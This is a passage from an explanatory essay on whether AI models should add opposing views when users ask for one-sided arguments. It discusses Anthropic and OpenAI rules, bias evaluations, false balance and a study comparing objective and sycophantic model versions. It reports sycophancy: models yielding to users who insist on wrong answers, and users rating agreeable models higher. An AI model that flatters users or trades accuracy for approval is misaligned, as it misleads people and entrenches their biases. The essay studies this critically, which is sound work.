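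A request for one side is different. In another example, a user asks for a persuasive speech for an election candidate. The model writes it, and OpenAI does not indicate that it should add the case against. Users can also override the objectivity rule. A stricter rule forbids the model to steer people by omitting viewpoints, but it applies to a model pursuing its own agenda, and the bus user's list follows the user's.

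OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither summary mentions a change to these rules, although the August update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. So if both assistants follow their written instructions, Claude will give the bus user some objections and ChatGPT may give none.

### What the companies' tests measure

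Both companies test their models for political bias. *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness* describes a test from November 2025 with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. The prompts in each pair make the same request, such as writing a persuasive essay or a joke, from opposing viewpoints. A language model grades whether both sides got the same depth and engagement, whether the replies acknowledged opposing perspectives, and whether the tested model refused.

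Fortune (2025) reports scores on the first measure of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but Anthropic still includes a section on political even-handedness in a 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.

A model can get a perfect score for even-handedness without ever mentioning the other side. Suppose it gives every supporter of free buses ten good arguments in favour and every opponent ten equally good arguments against. The grader would find no slant because both sides get the same depth, yet the model is helping both groups become more one-sided. The measure detects whether a model favours one side of an issue, but not whether it favours whichever side the user is on. The second measure, on opposing perspectives, is much more relevant to myside bias.

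*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* reports that OpenAI's October 2025 test checks whether ChatGPT expresses political opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional political language, or covers a contested topic one-sidedly. The article also notes that OpenAI never defines "bias". One-sided coverage is the most relevant fault here, though a grader might not count it when the user has asked for one side.

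OpenAI also tests how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations, each written to test one of 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Since the Spec lets users ask for persuasive material, a reply with ten unopposed arguments for free buses would probably pass.

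All of these tests score only the model's replies, not what people believed before and after reading them, so even a model with a perfect score might strengthen myside bias. The two bias tests also cover only politics, so they wouldn't show whether a model gives balanced replies about personal quarrels. Sycophancy had larger effects in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, so someone who asks for reasons their sister was wrong to miss the wedding may need a balanced default more than the bus user does.

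### Choosing a default

A developer who wants a balanced default has to decide which requests it applies to. Someone who asks for reasons to call their cat Luna doesn't need arguments for another name. Anthropic's wording covers nearly any position that people argue about. A narrower rule might cover only contested or high-stakes questions, but then the model would have to decide which questions those are, and a user's confidence might influence that decision, for example if a campaigner describes the benefits of free buses as settled.

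The user's purpose matters as much as the subject, and the model could ask whether the arguments are for a speech or for making a decision. However, Anthropic tells Opus 4.6 not to open with questions about minor details, but to make a reasonable attempt and note its assumption at the end. The same approach might work here. The assistant could give the ten arguments, say that it has assumed they are for a speech, and add the two objections that someone still deciding would most need to know.

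Opposing points can come before, within or after the requested arguments. Anthropic chose the end, which lets advocates delete them easily but lets everyone else do the same. Placing them first would make them hard to miss but might annoy a user who asked for something else. Placing them within the list would pair each argument with its main weakness. For example, the claim that free buses replace car journeys could be followed by the point that many new passengers would otherwise have walked. This shows the user how strong each argument is, but it leaves out objections that don't apply to any one of the ten arguments, such as the services the city might cut to replace the fare money.

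No experiment has compared these positions for the opposing points. Leung and Urminsky's chatbot replies ended with caveats, but beliefs still moved apart, which is a reason to doubt that putting opposing points at the end works. But Enke's reminder worked while people were making their estimates, and points at the end of a reply are the last thing users read before they decide.

A few strong objections are probably better than a long list. The last few on a long list will usually be weak, and a committed supporter can dismiss those and feel they have dealt with the opposition. If the model gives only one objection, it might choose one that is easy to answer. Asking for the two or three that informed opponents consider most important would limit both risks. The model should also avoid refuting them to suit the user, since seeing objections refuted can leave people more convinced of their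 view than if they had seen none.

Finally, the assistant can include the opposing points or only offer them. An offer such as "Would you like the main objections?" respects the request and may serve as a slight reminder that objections exist. But, as with the button, people who are sure of their view have little reason to accept. One compromise is to state the main objection in the offer: "The main objection is that replacing the fare money could mean fewer buses. I can set out the full case against if that would help." Everyone who reads the reply then learns the most important objection, and the user decides whether to hear the rest.

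### One-sided work and the user's autonomy

Many people have good reasons to want only one side. A lawyer writes for a client, a charity writes a funding appeal, and a student in a debating competition has to defend whichever side they drew. Objections would spoil any of these texts, but a balanced default can put them in the assistant's reply, outside the document. The bus user's letter to the council can argue entirely for free buses, with a note underneath about what the council is likely to ask. Many advocates would find that note useful, since they will eventually have to answer the objections.

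Debate practice is a harder case. A student who wants the assistant to play an opponent for 20 minutes doesn't want it to break role after every turn to present the other side. A sensible rule would let the assistant present the other side once at the end, or not at all if the student has explained the exercise.

Labelling is another way to allow one-sided work. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version of the Spec, calls it "a cheap hack" to write persuasive content and then add a line about believing what you want. It proposes that the model avoid persuasion where possible and say explicitly when it is being persuasive. Anthropic's instruction to present an argument as other people's case partly follows this proposal. A label is short and doesn't interfere with the argument, but like the warnings that Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested without success, it doesn't supply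 any of the missing points.

The objection from autonomy is that an adult who asks for ten arguments in favour should get them, without correction from a company that thinks it knows what they should read. In its Model Spec, OpenAI describes forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy, and it wants models to support users' explorations without trying to influence their conclusions. Anthropic has similar concerns and, according to Fortune, trained Claude not to push users to "challenge their perspectives".

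That seems to conflict with Anthropic's own rule about ending with opposing views, but giving someone an objection is different from telling them to reconsider. Users can ignore a reply's mention of the lost fare money, but a reply that suggests they have thought about buses too narrowly judges them without being asked. Autonomy also depends on knowing the options, and a broader reply may be closer to what people wanted if, as Leung and Urminsky's survey suggests, they seldom slant their questions on purpose.

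The objection is stronger against a rule that users can't switch off. Someone who has read the case against free buses and asks the assistant to leave it out has made an informed choice. OpenAI handles this well by letting users override the default. But in ChatGPT itself, the model must not let third parties introduce omissions that would undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

The Model Spec limits political persuasion even when the user asks for it. In another example, a 41-year-old father of two says he plans to vote for a certain candidate and asks the assistant to change his view. The model may give him relevant information and general arguments for the rival candidate, but it may not tailor its persuasion to him. OpenAI's reason is that otherwise anyone could get around its ban on targeted political manipulation by pretending to be the target.

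Forbidding the model from tailoring arguments to personal details may make them only slightly less persuasive, because such tailoring hardly helped in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The loss would be greater if the restriction also prevented the model from addressing the user's stated reasons, which the debunking chatbot in Costello and colleagues' study was designed to do. A rule could let the model respond to someone's reasons while still forbidding arguments that exploit their age or family.

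### Added length and the preference for agreement

Opposing arguments make a reply longer, and developers are trying to make replies shorter. In the prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, the instructions that require opposing perspectives also require Claude to keep caveats brief and spend most of the reply on the main answer. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce unnecessary caveats. These pressures favour covering the opposing view in one quick sentence at the end, which is probably the least effective form of balance.

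Length is less of an objection if opposing points replace some of the supporting arguments. A model's last few supporting arguments are likely to be its weakest, as with Perkins's students. A reply with seven arguments and three objections is about as long as one with ten arguments. It gives the user fewer arguments than they asked for, so the assistant should explain why. Leung and Urminsky's broad chatbot kept its replies to the same length as the narrow one's, and people found them about as useful.

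That result came from people who wanted to learn about a subject, but people who discuss their own opinions seem to prefer agreement. Iyer reports that participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and more trustworthy. A developer whose model adds objections might therefore lose users to one whose model doesn't.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured this drawback with a recent model, GPT-5.4 mini. They tested a baseline with no extra instructions and three versions with different instructions. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits, point out problems in the user's reasoning and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, while remaining respectful. The soft sycophantic version could criticise only gently, and the hard sycophantic version put agreement ahead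 of accuracy.

The researchers first tested the four versions without human participants. The versions were about equally accurate on ordinary knowledge questions, at 53% to 54%, but differed greatly when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer. Next, 200 people each discussed three proposals with one version: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. The table shows each version's accuracy under pressure and two results from these discussions.

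| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions after which opinions were more extreme | Discussions after which confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Soft sycophantic | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Hard sycophantic | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

People liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, they rated it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard sycophantic version. They rated their satisfaction with it at 3.76 and their trust in it at 3.73, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy–approval gap. They add that people didn't knowingly prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy tests and the discussions were separate tasks, and they cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI.

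The table suggests that the objective version made opinions harden less often, which is the effect a balanced default should have. The evidence is weak, though, because the paper doesn't test this difference and each version had only about 50 people. People were significantly more likely to lose confidence with the objective version than with the baseline, but the overall difference among the four versions just missed significance after a correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.056). The four versions hardly differed in how often people changed their opinions at all.

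In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the objective version added more words than those with the soft sycophantic one, but their final emails were no better. So candour can reduce approval without any visible benefit, at least when the task is as easy as writing a complaint about noisy neighbours.

These results probably overstate the drawbacks of a balanced default. The objective version told people what was wrong with their reasoning, whereas an assistant that supplies ten arguments for free buses and then mentions two objections does what the user asked without criticising anyone. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of tone. A study could separate them by giving everyone the same ten arguments and varying only what follows.

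The results also suggest that developers gain little by making an assistant more agreeable. Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time. Users' preference for agreement is also a poor guide to what they need, because training on such preferences is one likely cause of sycophancy.

### False balance

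The most serious objection to a balanced default is that it can create false balance, misleading people about the strength of the evidence by presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Chandra and colleagues' two-fact model shows how this affects a naive user, who assumes the facts they see are a random sample.

In that model, each fact multiplies the odds on the truth by 1.5 or by 1/1.5, depending on which way it points. If the assistant gives one of each, the combined likelihood ratio is

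1.5 × 1/1.5 = 1

and the user's belief stays where it was. This happens in every round, however many rounds there are and however strongly the full evidence favours one side.

The next table compares this assistant with two others. Each can draw on ten facts in every round. The figures show a naive user's belief in the falsehood after 20 rounds, calculated from the average change in log-odds.

| Facts shown in each round | User who starts at 50% | User who starts at 80% |
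|---|---|---|
| Two chosen at random | 4% | 14% |
| One for and one against | 50% | 80% |
| One chosen to support the falsehood | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Forced balance keeps a mistaken user from becoming more mistaken, but it also prevents them from learning. Someone who starts out 80% sure of a falsehood is still 80% sure after 40 true facts. Understanding the rule doesn't help. With ten facts available, the assistant can find one for each side in about 99.4% of rounds whichever side is right, so the user can't infer which side is right from seeing both.

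A rule requiring balance does less damage when the assistant can admit that it has found no objection. If the assistant had only two facts in each round, both would point the same way 52% of the time, and a rule that demanded one fact for each side would then force it to invent one. If it could instead present both facts and say that it had none for the other side, the user would get all the evidence. A default should therefore allow a reply such as "I know of no serious objection to this".

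Real arguments also differ in strength, unlike the facts in the model. Suppose a supporting point has a likelihood ratio of 3 and an opposing one has a ratio of 1/1.5. Together they double the odds, so a user who started at 50% should end at 67%. Giving equal numbers of points for each side misleads people only if they count the points instead of weighing them, or if the assistant makes a weak objection sound as good as a strong argument.

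Anthropic's rule creates some risk of this because it makes no exception for settled questions. Ending with opposing perspectives is a valuable correction when a user asks Claude to argue that vaccines are dangerous. But if a user asks for the case that vaccines are safe, the rule, read literally, would have Claude end with the views of people who think they aren't. The phrase "or empirical disputes" lets Claude end instead with what researchers actually disagree about, such as how long protection lasts. Anthropic's instructions about politicians tell Opus 5 to state settled facts and broad consensus plainly, and Anthropic could extend that to persuasive requests in general.

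OpenAI's rule of proportionate attention comes closer to solving the problem, but a reply with the right proportions can still understate the evidence. In an average round of the ten-fact model, six facts favour the truth and four oppose it. Seeing all ten would multiply a user's odds by 2.25 (1.5 twice) and move them from 50% to 69%. A shorter reply with three facts for and two against has the same proportions, but it multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and moves the user to 60%.

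Stating the weight of evidence can fix this. Suppose the assistant shows one fact on each side and adds that six of the ten relevant findings support the claim. A user who understands and believes this should again reach 69%. In practice, the statement has to do more than count findings, because the six may all come from the same flawed survey and the other four may be much better. The assistant might add, for example, that the best studies agree that free travel brings more passengers but disagree about how many of them would otherwise have driven.

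### Who weighs the evidence

A statement about the weight of evidence is only as reliable as the judgement behind it, and the user's opinion can distort that judgement if the assistant makes it during the conversation. In the model above, telling a user that six of ten findings support them has the same effect as showing them two more supporting facts. An assistant that told both supporters and opponents that the evidence slightly favoured them would be sycophantic while appearing balanced.

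Developers can test whether a model's assessment depends on the user's apparent opinion by changing that opinion and keeping the question the same. A model with a fixed slant would pass this test too, so passing wouldn't show that the assessment is right. Tsirtsis and colleagues found such slants when models edited people's texts.

A developer could instead decide in advance how much weight each view gets on the most common questions. That would be more consistent, but it would let a company decide what counts as settled. It would also need a clear standard, and OpenAI's has two parts that can conflict. For example, many people believe that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, but most academic economists reject this. A model will give that view far more space if it follows popular acceptance than if it follows expert opinion.

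Handing the decision to an automated grader only moves the problem to the grader. OpenAI once built a model to rank replies according to the Model Spec, so that it could compare the Spec with the preferences of members of the public. OpenAI acknowledged that the rankings would depend on the model used, because the Spec leaves much unspecified, and that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced that model. Guo and Wolfe checked their grading instructions against human judgements of sample replies. This helps to show that the grader applies the Spec as people do, but not that a reply about rent control gives the evidence the right weight.

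Users can do some of the judging themselves if the assistant shows the evidence for its assessment. For example, it can cite a meta-analysis of 50 experiments, which users can look up, instead of saying "most experts disagree", which they have to take on trust. Few people will look up the study, but a journalist or a rival company might, and that gives the developer a reason to be careful.

A question such as whether buses should be free has no single weight of evidence. Studies can measure how many passengers free travel attracts and how many of them used to drive, but not whether those gains are worth a less frequent service or who ought to pay. An assistant could tell the user who asked about buses how good the evidence is for each factual claim in its ten arguments, then describe the choice between free buses and more frequent ones without rating one above the other.
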